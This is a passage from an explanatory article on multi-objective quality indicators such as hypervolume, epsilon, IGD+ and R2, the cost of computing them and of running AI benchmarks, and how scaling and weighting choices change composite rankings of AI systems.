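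They recommend a formula from earlier work by Ishibuchi and others, r = 1 + 1/H, where H is a whole number unrelated to the hypervolume H above. It is the number of steps along each edge of an evenly spaced grid on a triangular front, chosen to be as large as possible without giving the grid more points than the set under comparison. For 100 points and three objectives, H is 12 and r is about 1.08, close to the usual value. For 275 points and ten objectives, H is only 3 and r is 4/3.

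In one example, Pang and Ishibuchi compare two sets of 275 points on a ten-objective front, one covering the whole front and the other only its interior. With a reference point of 1.1, the interior set has the larger hypervolume (2.40 against 1.33, in millionths). With 4/3, the set covering the whole front has the larger hypervolume (0.0054 against 0.0035). They also asked ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 for a reference point for two, three, five and ten objectives, ten times each, and both models suggested 1.1 every time. These models are old, but 1.1 is still used by convention.

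The formula is meant for comparing large sets, and it is little help in ranking a handful of AI systems. For A, B, C and D on four measures, it puts the reference point as far below the nadir as the nadir is below the ideal, at (0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.40). C's hypervolume is then 1.2 times B's. The conventional setting of 1.1 puts the reference point at (0.57, 0.57, 0.57, 0.58), which makes C's hypervolume 4.1 times B's.

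Taking the reference point from the systems under comparison also means that adding one system can reverse the ranking of two others, even though neither has changed. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) takes the worst value on each objective over all the methods tested and subtracts a tenth of the range. When A, B, C and D are scored individually with this rule, B beats A by 4%. Adding a reckless system that scores 0.30 on refusing harmful requests and 0.60 on everything else lowers the refusal reference to 0.24. A's weak refusals then count for much more, and A beats B by a factor of 5.8.

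*Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (2026) rescales its scores from 0 at the minimum to 1 at the maximum and uses zero as the reference point. A point that scores 0 on any measure therefore has zero hypervolume. If the minimum and maximum came from A, B, C and D, every system except C would have zero hypervolume, because each of the others has the lowest score on some measure.

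A rule for placing the reference point can also fail when the gaps in quality are large. Tang, Liang and Li (2026), in *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems*, found that with a reference point just beyond the nadir, sometimes only the best algorithm had a hypervolume above zero. They instead generated random solutions and placed the reference point slightly beyond the worst values among the non-dominated ones, so its position didn't depend on which algorithms were compared. For AI systems, a fixed older model could serve the same purpose.

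### Hypervolume in the alignment of AI models

In alignment, which means training a model to behave as people want, researchers often report hypervolume when they train for several aims at once. *APEX* (2026) does so for a text-to-image model, using four measures: legibility of words in the image (OCR accuracy), predicted human preference (PickScore), freedom from visual defects (DeQA) and beauty (Aesthetic). The APEX method changes how much weight each measure gets during training. The paper compares it with fixed equal weights and with two models, each trained on a single measure.

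In the main comparison, the reference point is the untrained base model and each method has a single final model, so a method's hypervolume is the product of its four gains over the base model. APEX gets 4.49 × 10⁻⁵, 10.9 times the result for fixed weights. APEX scores lower than fixed weights on legible text (0.83 against 0.88), so it does not Pareto-dominate them, although the paper says the hypervolume figure "quantifies this Pareto dominance".

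The paper's training curves use a different reference point, based on performance early in training. The next table applies that point, and separately zero, to the paper's published final scores. Only the first column of results comes from the paper.

| Method | Reference: base model | Reference: early training | Reference: zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX | 0.0000449 | 0.00089 | 0.385 |
| PickScore specialist | 0.0000111 | 0.00066 | 0.312 |
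| Fixed weights | 0.0000041 | 0.00038 | 0.358 |
| OCR specialist | 0 | 0.00019 | 0.343 |

The 10.9-fold figure alone leaves out several important details. APEX comes first each time, but its lead over fixed weights shrinks from 10.9-fold to 2.3-fold and then to 8%. (The paper's own figure with the early-training point is 3.2-fold, using ten checkpoints from each training run.) The ranking of the other three methods also changes. The OCR specialist has the best text score, 0.92, but gets zero in the first column because it scores below the base model on defects (4.06 against 4.07) and beauty (5.32 against 5.39). All the results come from single training runs, so a difference of 0.01 could easily be chance. The paper does explain its choice of reference points and describes the single-model figure as a stand-in for overall improvement.

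In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used hypervolume to compare sets of language models. They trained versions of Llama-2 7B for different balances between harmlessness and helpfulness, then used reward models (models that score answers) to rate the responses to 2,000 prompts. Each version's average rewards gave one point. Their method reached a hypervolume of 0.7526, compared with 0.6325 for RiC and 0.5074 for MODPO. They do not state the reference point, so readers cannot tell how much these gaps depend on it.

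The methods also differed in their number of points. MODPO and one other method had five versions each because of their cost, and the rest had eleven. Extra points can raise hypervolume but never lower it, so having fewer points put MODPO at a disadvantage against RiC.

A more serious problem is that RiC came second on hypervolume even though 41.88% of its responses had collapsed, compared with 13.99% for MODPO and 7.03% for Gu and colleagues' own method. They counted a response as collapsed if it had fewer than five words or repeated a short phrase more than three times. The two reward models did not penalise these responses enough to change the order, and hypervolume is calculated only from the reward models' scores.

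Hypervolume also doesn't measure whether users get the balance they asked for. If a developer swapped the labels on A's original and cautious settings, the set of points and its hypervolume would stay the same, but people who chose caution would get the version that refuses fewer harmful requests. For this reason, *UniARM* (2026) also reports the mean inner product. This is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by the weight the user gave to that aim, averaged over users. *Which Preferences to Train On?* reports both numbers too.

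## What do the other indicators from multi-objective optimisation measure?

Hypervolume measures how far a set of systems improves on a poor reference point. Other common indicators measure how far the set falls short of good scores. The additive epsilon indicator and inverted generational distance (IGD) use a reference set, a list of score vectors that represents the Pareto front. R2 uses an ideal point. Lower values are better for these three indicators.

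The indicators differ in how closely their rankings agree with dominance. Hypervolume is Pareto-compliant, but not all of the others are. When one set is better than another by dominance, a weakly compliant indicator never gives the better set a worse value, but may give both sets the same value. An indicator that is not compliant at all can rank the worse set above the better one.

### The additive epsilon indicator

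For two systems x and y, with high scores good, the indicator is

ε(x, y) = the largest value of yᵢ − xᵢ over all measures i.

The additive ε-indicator is the smallest margin ε at which x ε-dominates y, which makes it x's largest shortfall against y on any measure. On measures 1 to 4, C trails A by 0.10 on task success and on answering harmless requests, so C needs an extra 0.10 on every measure to at least match A on all of them. A needs an extra 0.20 to do the same against C, because A's refusal score is 0.20 lower. The indicator is zero or negative exactly when x weakly dominates y. For B against E it is −0.05, so B could lose 0.05 on every measure and still at least match E.

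Ranking pairs of systems by which one needs the smaller increase can produce a cycle. A ranks above D (0.10 against 0.30), D above B (0.20 against 0.30), and B above A (0.20 against 0.30).

For a set S and a reference set R, Tanabe and Ishibuchi (2020), in *An Analysis of Quality Indicators Using Approximated Optimal Distributions*, give the formula

ε(S) = max over r in R of [min over x in S of ε(x, r)].

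Each reference vector is compared with the member of S that comes closest to matching it, and the set's value is the worst of these results. This scale is coarse. With A, B, C and D as the reference set, the six possible pairs take only two values, 0.10 for {A, B}, {A, C} and {C, D}, and 0.20 for the rest. Korogi and Tanabe (2025) also found this coarseness in *Analyzing the Landscape of the Indicator-based Subset Selection Problem*. They took about 50 points on each of seven three-objective fronts and scored every possible choice of five, around two million per front. With the epsilon indicator, swapping one point for another often left the value unchanged.

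Because of such ties, the indicator is only weakly compliant. If D's refusal score rose from 0.70 to 0.75, the new D would dominate the old one, but its value would stay at 0.30 because its worst shortfall is on task success. A's value is also 0.30, but its worst shortfall is on refusing harmful requests. Anyone who publishes the value should therefore name the measure with the worst shortfall. As with ε-dominance, a loss of 0.10 counts the same on every measure.

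### IGD and its corrected form

IGD averages distances from the reference set:

IGD(S) = (1/|R|) × Σ over r in R of [min over x in S of d(x, r)],

where |R| is the number of reference vectors and d(x, r) = √Σ(rᵢ − xᵢ)² is the ordinary straight-line distance. A set needs to lie close to the front and cover all of it to get a low value. As *HEMO* (2026) explains, a set concentrated in one region stays far from the reference vectors elsewhere.

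However, distance also grows when a system is better than a reference vector on some measure. Suppose the front on task success and refusal of harmful requests has two specialists, at (0.90, 0.10) and (0.10, 0.90), and an all-rounder at (0.80, 0.80). One developer sells range P, with one system scoring (0.70, 0.70). Another sells range Q, with two systems scoring (0.70, 0.20) and (0.20, 0.70). Q has the better IGD, even though P's system dominates both of Q's.

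| Reference vector | IGD distance, P | IGD distance, Q | IGD+ distance, P | IGD+ distance, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.10) | 0.632 | 0.224 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| (0.80, 0.80) | 0.141 | 0.608 | 0.141 | 0.608 |
| (0.10, 0.90) | 0.632 | 0.224 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Average | 0.469 | 0.352 | 0.180 | 0.336 |

P's system refuses harmful requests far more often than the first specialist does, by 0.60, and IGD counts this advantage as distance. IGD+ counts only shortfalls. It replaces d with

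d⁺(x, r) = √Σ(max{rᵢ − xᵢ, 0})²,

which puts P first. The software library moocore includes a similar case from the literature among its tests, with low scores good and three points in each set. IGD is 3.71 for the better set and 2.59 for the worse one, while IGD+ is 1.48 and 2.26.

*Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities* (2023) traces the fault to the score that IGD implicitly gives each system, which can fall when the system improves. Changing the score to prevent this makes the indicator weakly compliant. IGD+ can still tie two sets when one is better, although an example on RDocumentation, a site of manuals for the R programming language, labels it simply "Pareto compliant".

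### R2 and the claim that only hypervolume complies

R2 imagines many users with different priorities and lets each choose the best system for them. A weighting w gives each measure a share of a user's concern, and the shares add up to 1. With ideal point z and a list W of weightings,

R2(S) = (1/|W|) × Σ over w in W of [min over x in S of (max over i of wᵢ(zᵢ − xᵢ))].

The innermost part is a system's largest weighted shortfall from the ideal, usually called its Chebyshev score.

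Three users might choose among systems A, B and C, which are scored on task success and refusal of harmful requests, with an ideal point of (1, 1). The first user cares only about task success and picks A, which has a shortfall of 0.10. The second cares only about refusals and picks B, which also has a shortfall of 0.10. The third weights both equally and picks C, which falls short by 0.20 on each measure, and the weighting halves each shortfall to 0.10. R2 is the average across the three users, 0.10. Without C, the third user would pick B at 0.15, and R2 would rise to 0.117.

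Adding a system that scores (0.85, 0.70) leaves R2 at 0.10 because none of the three users picks it, even though none of A, B and C dominates it. R2 is only weakly compliant when the list of weightings is fixed. A user who gave task success two-thirds of the weight would pick the new system, but the list has no such user.

In *Reinvestigating the R2 Indicator Achieving Pareto Compliance by Integration*, Schäpermeier and Kerschke (2024) replace the list with every possible weighting, all equally likely, and calculate the exact average as an integral. For two objectives, they sort the non-dominated systems, find the range of weightings over which each is the best choice, and add up the integrals over those ranges. In the example, B is the best choice when task success has less than 40% of the weight, A when it has more than two-thirds, and C in between. The exact R2 of the three is 0.0992,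 and adding the new system lowers it to 0.0970. The exact indicator is Pareto-compliant because every new non-dominated system is the best choice for some range of weightings.

This overturns the common claim that only hypervolume and indicators based on it are compliant. In 2020, Tanabe and Ishibuchi called hypervolume the only known compliant indicator, and Guerreiro and colleagues allowed only indicators based on it. Schäpermeier and Kerschke point out that the first paper on R2, from 1998, used a continuous range of weightings and already described R2's compliance. Later researchers mostly used lists of weightings, so their versions of R2 were no longer compliant.

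*Exact Calculation and Properties of the R2 Multiobjective Quality Indicator* (2024) also proves that exact R2 improves with every improvement by dominance, provided that the ideal point is strictly better than every system on every measure. The paper adapts a hypervolume algorithm to calculate exact R2. Software may be more limited. The exact function in moocore supports only two objectives, according to its *r2_exact* page. However, in a test by Schäpermeier and Kerschke on the best of 100,000 random candidates, a list of about 1,000 weightings approximated the exact value well.

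### Which of them suit AI systems

IGD, IGD+ and the set version of epsilon require a reference set that represents the true Pareto front, which is unknown for AI systems. Li and colleagues consider such indicators a poor fit for practical problems for this reason. The usual substitute is to pool the results of all the methods under comparison and keep the non-dominated ones, as *HEMO* and *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) both do.

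With a pooled reference set, each system's result depends on which other systems are included. When the reference set is A, B, C and D, C has the best IGD+ on measures 1 to 4 (0.113), followed by A (0.166), B (0.181), D (0.221) and E (0.280). Suppose B's developer releases a near-copy of B that scores (0.71, 0.89, 0.60, 0.80). The near-copy joins the front, which now has two vectors close to B. B's value falls to 0.147 and A's rises to 0.194, so B overtakes A although neither system has changed.

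Freezing the reference set prevents this, but then the indicators don't measure later progress, which is a serious drawback in a field where new systems keep passing the old ones. For example, the group {A, B, C, D} has an IGD and an IGD+ of zero when its own scores are the reference set. If A's developer then raised its task success from 0.90 to 0.95, IGD+ would stay at zero and IGD would rise to 0.0125, as if the group had become worse.

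The pairwise epsilon indicator avoids the problem by comparing two sets directly. Tanabe and Li (2023) note in *Quality Indicators for Preference-based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization Using a Reference Point* that such indicators generally need no information about the front but show only relative quality. That is enough for a buyer choosing between two candidates, and a result such as "at most 0.10 worse on any measure" is easy to understand.

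R2 doesn't need the front either. Its ideal point is easy to choose when the measures are rates, since no system can score above 1. R2 suits a developer's range of models better than a single system, because it is meant to show how well a range serves different users. However, the even spread of weightings is an assumption about those users, and the same spread is unlikely to represent both a hospital and a games company.

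The choice of indicator can affect the ranking. Korogi and Tanabe found that rankings from different indicators mostly agreed in direction, but the strength of agreement varied greatly with the pair of indicators and the shape of the front. Li and colleagues add that IGD rewards evenly spaced points, while hypervolume rewards "knee" points, the balanced compromises where improving one measure further would make another much worse.

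### Several indicators in one chart

*A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework for Analyzing Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs in Machine Learning Systems* (Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues, 2025) uses five indicators to compare systems. Each "system" is a family of medical imaging models that strike different balances between accurate diagnosis and equal treatment of patient groups. The indicators are hypervolume, the number of non-dominated models (as a fraction of the highest number in the comparison), the share of the family that is non-dominated, how evenly the non-dominated models are spaced, and how much of the front's range they span. A radar chart plots each indicator on its own axis, and the area inside the resulting shape, scaled from 0 to 1, serves as an overall score.

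They tested two families on each of three datasets. mBRSET has 5,164 retinal images, and fairness there meant similar error rates for obese and non-obese patients. Shenzhen has 662 chest X-rays, and they assessed fairness between men and women. The Harvard glaucoma dataset has 3,300 maps of the retina, and they assessed fairness by both gender and race.

| Dataset and family | Hypervolume | Number | Share | Evenness | Spread | Area |
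|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBRSET, DenseNet | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| mBRSET, transformer | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Shenzhen, DenseNet | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Shenzhen, transformer | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Glaucoma, trained for gender fairness | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Glaucoma, trained for racial fairness | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

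Hypervolume and area agree on the first two datasets but disagree on glaucoma, where Özbulak and colleagues follow the area and prefer the family trained for racial fairness. In their simulation, an adjustable system with a hypervolume of 0.09 had an area of 0.43, while a fixed system with a hypervolume of 0.24 had an area of 0.12. A fixed system has one point, so its spread is zero however good it is. They call hypervolume the more reliable measure when the two conflict, which is hard to reconcile with their preference on glaucoma.

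Another weakness of the area is that it depends on the order of the axes. With five axes, it equals the sum of the products of neighbouring values, divided by 5. If the axes for Shenzhen ran in the order number, spread, hypervolume, evenness, share, the published values would give about 0.25 for DenseNet and 0.26 for the transformer, which reverses the result. The separate values in the table don't have this problem, and they show that DenseNet leads on everything except spread.

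Özbulak and colleagues acknowledge that weighting all five indicators equally may be undesirable, and that the computation needed to calculate them grows exponentially with the number of objectives. They suggest IGD as an alternative that needs less computation, though IGD+ would be safer because it cannot give a dominated set a better score than the set that dominates it.

A family can also score higher on number and spread by including models that nobody should use. In both glaucoma families, the paper lists a model with no measured gap between patient groups, an accuracy of 0.54 and an F1 score of 0.70 (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms). A model that diagnosed glaucoma in every patient would get these figures if 54% of the test patients had the disease. The share in the whole dataset is 53%. Such a model would be useless for diagnosis, but because it treats all groups equally,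 it can still count as non-dominated and extend the family's spread.

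## How many measures can the calculations handle?

The exponential growth in computation that Özbulak and colleagues mention is a problem for hypervolume, but not for every calculation on a table of scores. It matters much less when there are few systems. For a leaderboard of up to about twenty systems, an ordinary computer can calculate hypervolume across hundreds of measures, and the cost of running the tests becomes a limit long before computing power does.

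Pareto comparison takes little computation. Comparing every system with every other on every measure takes at most about n²m comparisons for n systems and m measures. That is 20,000 comparisons for 20 systems and 50 measures, and 100 million for 1,000 systems and 100 measures, which a laptop can do in about a second. The additive epsilon indicator and IGD also take little computation, because they only require one pass through the pairs of systems and reference vectors.

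Search algorithms have a harder task, since they check each new candidate against all the non-dominated ones found so far. Allmendinger and colleagues tested four methods of keeping such a list up to date, using 3 to 20 objectives. They gave each method 65,536 candidates in random order, far more than any leaderboard contains. Running time grew exponentially with the number of objectives, largely because the list also grew. With eight or more objectives, even methods designed to skip most comparisons took time roughly in proportion to the length of the list.

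### Why exact hypervolume becomes hard

The hypervolume of one system is a product, so an extra measure adds one multiplication. Several systems are harder to handle because their boxes overlap. One early method cuts the dominated region into slices, like the three strips that gave A, B and C an area of 0.77 on two measures. With three measures, each slice is a slab, and finding the area of its base is a two-measure problem. With four measures, each slice requires solving a three-measure problem, and so on. There can be as many slices as systems, so each added measure can multiply the work by the number of systems, n. Guerreiro and colleagues give the method's worst-case growth as n^(m−1), where m is the number of measures.

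Of the algorithms Guerreiro and colleagues list, Chan's has the best general bound on running time. For n systems and m measures, the bound grows as n^(m/3) times powers of log n. With 1,000 systems, n^(m/3) equals 10^m, so each added measure multiplies this factor by ten. Guerreiro and colleagues found no available implementation of Chan's algorithm, and they recommend other programs that are slower in theory.

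A much better exact method probably doesn't exist, because calculating hypervolume is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp-P-hard") when the number of measures has no limit. The class #P contains problems that ask for the number of solutions when each solution is easy to check, such as how many timetables a school could draw up without clashes. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. A problem is #P-hard if an efficient method for it would lead to efficient methods for every problem in #P, and most computer scientists think some of those problems have none.

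*Approximating the least hypervolume contributor* (Bringmann and Friedrich, 2008) uses a construction that links hypervolume to counting. A simplified version has three switches, each with its own measure, and two conditions: switch 1 or 2 must be on, and switch 2 or 3 must be on. Each condition becomes a system that scores 1 on the measures for the switches it names and 2 on the remaining measure, which gives (1, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 1). The space from 0 to 2 on the three measures consists of eight unit cubes, one for each setting of the switches, with the lower half of each measure standing for "off". Each system dominates exactly the cubes whose settings break its condition. Each dominates two cubes and they share one, so their joint hypervolume is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. Three settings therefore break at least one condition, and the other five satisfy both. With 100 switches and a long list of conditions,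 the same calculation would count solutions among 2^100 settings.

### Estimating hypervolume by sampling

Monte Carlo sampling avoids calculating the overlaps. It draws random points from a box that contains the whole dominated region, checks whether any system dominates each point, and multiplies the share of dominated points by the volume of the box. On measures 1 to 4, with a reference point of zero, the exact hypervolume of A, B, C and D together is 0.482, so about 482 of every 1,000 random points with coordinates between 0 and 1 should fall in the region.

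If the true share is p and there are s points, the standard error of the estimated share is √(p(1 − p)/s). The number of measures does not appear in this formula because each point gives only a yes or a no. The time needed to check each point grows in proportion to the number of measures. Because s is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many points. In the example, 1,000 points give a standard error of 0.016 and 4,000 give 0.008. C adds only 0.022 to the total, so with 1,000 points we could barely tell whether C was in the group.

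The formula gives the error as a share of the whole box, so the error can be large relative to a tiny hypervolume. A system that scores 0.80 on each of 50 measures has a hypervolume of about 0.000014. Probably none of 10,000 random points would fall in its region, and reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value would take about seven million points. Bringmann and Friedrich cite their earlier algorithm, which guarantees a relative error of ε with a chosen probability, in time proportional to nm/ε². Halving the error still takes four times as long, but the time grows only in proportion to the number of measures.

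Allmendinger and colleagues compared sampling with two exact methods on artificial fronts of 1,000 points, with 4, 6, 8 and 10 objectives. They sampled until the confidence interval for the hypervolume was no wider than 0.005, on a scale where the maximum is 1. The exact methods were faster with four objectives, sampling took about as long as they did with six, and sampling was clearly faster with eight and ten. Making the interval five times narrower would take about 25 times as long, and sampling would then be faster only with ten objectives. The number of objectives at which sampling becomes faster is approximate, because the exact methods' running times came from earlier papers and the comparison includes a correction for different processors.

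Contributions are harder to estimate than totals. A contribution is the difference between two hypervolumes that may be almost equal, so a small error in either can be larger than the contribution itself. Many search algorithms discard the candidate with the smallest contribution. Bringmann and Friedrich prove that finding this candidate is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. Even finding a candidate whose contribution is within a fixed factor of the smallest is NP-hard.

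They nevertheless offer a method that is usually fast. For each candidate, it finds a small box around the region that only this candidate dominates and samples inside that box. After each round, it drops the candidates whose contributions are clearly too large to be the smallest, then halves the margin of error for the rest. It stops when one candidate remains or when the leading candidate's contribution is close enough to the minimum. In the tests, it had to be within 1%, with at most a one-in-a-million chance of error.

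According to the paper's abstract, the method can handle 10,000 solutions in 100 dimensions "within a few seconds". The results section makes a weaker claim, that the method solved every 100-dimensional problem with fewer than 6,000 solutions within 100 seconds. The solutions were random points on artificial fronts. Bringmann and Friedrich expect the method to slow down when two contributions are nearly equal, which may happen more often with AI systems because developers release slightly different versions of the same model.

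### Why short lists escape the problem

With seven solutions and 100 measures, one exact method took 13 minutes and another took 7 hours, while Bringmann and Friedrich's method took half a millisecond. But these two exact methods are suited to problems with many solutions and few measures. For seven solutions, a much older method gives an exact answer almost instantly.

Inclusion–exclusion adds the volumes of all the boxes, subtracts the overlap of every pair, adds back the overlap of every three, and continues with alternating signs. Each overlap is a box whose side on each measure is the lowest score among the systems involved. For example, A and B overlap in a box with sides of 0.70, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.70. For A, B, C and D, the total volume covered is 1.168 − 1.164 + 0.608 − 0.130 = 0.482.

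For n systems, the number of boxes is 2^n − 1, however many measures there are. Four systems need 15 boxes, five need 31, seven need 127 and twenty need 1,048,575. Twenty systems on 50 measures need about 52 million multiplications, which a laptop can easily handle. Each additional system doubles the work, so the method becomes slow at around 30 systems and impractical at 50. Removing dominated systems first can greatly reduce the work. The largest arena collection that Shan and colleagues studied had 35 models, which would need 34 billion boxes, but only three of them were on the front, and those three need only seven boxes.

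The limit does matter when there are many systems and many measures. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, reports that the Pythia project released 154 checkpoints, or saved stages of training, for each of 16 language models, making 2,464 in total. If most of them were non-dominated on 20 measures, n^(m/3) would be about 4 × 10²², far too many operations for an ordinary computer. A sampling estimate with a million points would be feasible, since it would need at most about 50 billion comparisons. A product with several adjustable settings can also produce thousands of combinations. Even with fewer points, calculating hypervolume can become slow if a search or training program repeats it at every step.

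### What it costs to fill in the table

Every system has to be run on every measure before the calculations can start. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 test runs of nine models on nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) breaks down a later, larger set of results from the same leaderboard. The next table shows, for each of seven benchmarks, the cost of running one agent through it once, which is the cost of adding that measure for one system.

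| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Customer service | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| USACO | Competitive programming | 307 | $56 | $276 |
| CoreBench Hard | Reproducing research | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 65 | $67 | $625 |
| GAIA | Questions requiring web search | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
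| Mind2Web | Using websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |

The medians add up to $790, so testing 20 agents once on all seven benchmarks would cost about $15,800. Calculating the exact hypervolume of the results would take a few seconds. Even a minute on a rented computer at $1 an hour costs less than two cents, nearly a million times less than the tests. An eighth benchmark in the same price range would add between $440 and $5,520 to the cost of testing, while the calculation would need only one more multiplication per box.

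Prices vary greatly with the model. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of questions about Earth systems and natural hazards, lists costs from $43 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to $3,272 for Claude Fable 5. Running all forty construction-finance tasks in *CFAgentBench* (2026) five times cost less than $3 for each open-weight model (a model that anyone can download), while the same amount of text would cost about $57 at Claude Opus 4.8's list price. Hugging Face's article puts one agent's attempt at PaperBench, which involves replicating 20 machine-learning papers, at about $9,500.

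*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance is falling, but the total cost of benchmarking is rising, probably because newer models are larger and reason at greater length. Repeating tests to check reliability multiplies the cost. According to Hugging Face's article, running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000.

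Evaluators can cap the spending. In *AutoformBench*, Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave each of nine models up to $200 per proof for 341 mathematical proofs, or up to $68,200 per model. They point out that a lower cap still allows a fair comparison if it is the same for every model. But a low cap is risky when measuring a dangerous ability. In March 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results suggesting that modest limits on computing make models look less capable at cyber tasks than they are.

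Time is a constraint as well as money. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up a single benchmark could take a person a week before they built shared software for it, and that running agents one after another could take weeks. Running them on hundreds of machines at once cut the weeks to hours. Outside testers may not have that option. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some of them now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, often through a single connection shared with other testers, which limits how much they can run.

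Testing on fewer tasks saves time and money. According to Hugging Face's article, researchers have cut the computing for older question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same rankings. Agent benchmarks allow smaller cuts. Ndzomga's method removes 44% to 70% of the tasks by keeping only those that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, because tasks that almost every agent passes or fails are of little use for ranking them. In the hardest of five types of test, in which the new agents ran on unfamiliar software, the best selection method still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order.

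Predictions of the scores themselves were much less accurate. The shortened benchmarks are therefore better suited to rankings than to hypervolume or fixed limits, which depend on the size of the scores. Pareto comparison uses only the order of the scores, but it could also be unreliable because the order must be right on every measure. If each of five measures ordered 90% of pairs correctly and their errors were independent, all five would be right for only 59% of pairs.

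The filter is also a poor fit for many safety tests. If 99% of systems refuse a harmful request, the method would drop that request as uninformative, even though the evaluator may need to find the one system that complies.

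## How do scaling and weights decide a composite score?

A composite score combines a system's scores on several measures into one number, so that systems can be ranked. Building one means deciding which measures to include, how to normalise them (put them on a common scale), how much weight to give each, and how to combine them. *E Pluribus Unum* (2023), a set of guidelines for evaluating recommender systems, argues that the hard part is finding a formula that gives a rounded view of how a model behaves, since any formula will produce a number.

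The plain average is the simplest composite. On measures 1 to 4, it gives C a score of 0.7625, A and B 0.750 each, D 0.700 and E 0.6625. Each of the four decisions can change this ranking even when the systems stay the same.

### Putting measures on a common scale

The example's measures all run from 0 to 1, but real tables mix percentages with dollars, seconds and ratings. The most common remedy is min-max scaling, which gives the worst system on each measure 0, the best 1 and the others a value in proportion:

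(score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

Rescaling each measure to the same range breaks the tie between A and B in B's favour, 0.619 to 0.554. Truthfulness scores span only 0.20, while task success and refusals of harmful requests each span 0.30 and answers to harmless requests span 0.35. Rescaling therefore magnifies differences in truthfulness the most, which helps B because it is the most truthful system. The effect is the same as keeping the original scores and giving truthfulness 34% of the weight, task success and refusals 23% each, and answers to harmless requests 20%.

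Min-max scaling also makes each result depend on the other systems. With all five systems, C leads B by 0.628 to 0.619. Removing D would raise the lowest truthfulness score from 0.60 to 0.70, so a lead on that measure would count for twice as much. B would then lead C by 0.600 to 0.592.

A z-score depends on every score in the column, not just the highest and lowest. It is a system's score minus the column's average, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. One extreme system therefore distorts z-scores less, but a measure on which the systems barely differ still gains weight. In the example, z-scores put B ahead of C.

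Evaluators can avoid this dependence on the whole table by fixing the ends of the scale in advance. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection, the developer of the open-weight model Beam, rescales a score s on each test to (s − f)/(h − f), where f is the score of a model that Reflection wants at least to match and h is the score of a stronger model that serves as the current target. It does not clip rescaled scores below 0 or above 1. Reflection replaced the target with stronger models as development went on, and it warns that totals are directly comparable only when they use the same reference models.

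The choice of references can greatly affect the composite score. Suppose E is the lower reference and C the upper one. Their scores differ by 0.15 on task success and on harmless requests but by only 0.05 on refusals and on truthfulness, so a point on refusals or truthfulness counts three times as much as a point on the other two measures. B then scores 1.417 and A only 0.083, although their plain averages are equal. The upper reference must also be better than the lower one on every measure, because the formula would reward bad scores on any measure where it was worse.

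| System | Plain average | Min-max | z-scores | References E and C | Rank share (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.750 | 0.554 | 0.158 | 0.083 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.750 | 0.619 | 0.430 | 1.417 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.7625 | 0.628 | 0.419 | 1.000 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.700 | 0.333 | −0.470 | −0.250 | 0.55 |
| E | 0.6625 | 0.292 | −0.536 | 0 | 0.55 |

The last column replaces each score with the share of systems that do better on that measure, and then averages the shares.

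Comparing a score with a reference model's can also make it easier to interpret. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) compares a system's percentage of unsafe responses with a reference model's. A similar percentage earns the grade "moderate risk", and one at least four times as high earns "high risk". The stated reason is that nobody yet had evidence for absolute thresholds, whereas an existing model shows what level of safety is achievable. The benchmark has three candidate reference models and uses the lowest-scoring one on each test, to avoid relying on a single model.

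### Weights, stated and hidden

A plain average of four measures gives each a weight of 25%, and counting a measure twice changes those weights. If the table had two nearly identical tests of task success, task success would have 40% of the weight, and A (0.78) would overtake C (0.77). Duplicating harmless requests would also put A first, duplicating refusals would put B first, and duplicating truthfulness would leave B and C tied. The choice of tests can therefore decide which system ranks first, even if nobody sets weights explicitly.

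Grouping similar tests reduces this problem. Reflection averages the tests within each category, such as safety or instruction following, and then averages the categories, so an extra safety test takes weight only from the other safety tests. But someone still has to choose the categories. If task success formed a "capability" category and the other three measures formed a "safety" category, task success would have half the weight, and A would lead with 0.800, followed by C with 0.775 and B with 0.733.

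*Model Selection using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) points out that many established methods for choosing between statistical models are weighted sums with different weights. It repeats the usual advice from operations research to vary the weights and see whether the decision changes. In the example, suppose refusals get a weight w and the other three measures share the rest equally. A has the highest average when w is below 20%, C when it is between 20% and 33%, and B when it is higher. Equal weights (w = 25%) fall within C's fairly narrow range. A reader would learn more from seeing that range published than from C's lead of 0.0125.

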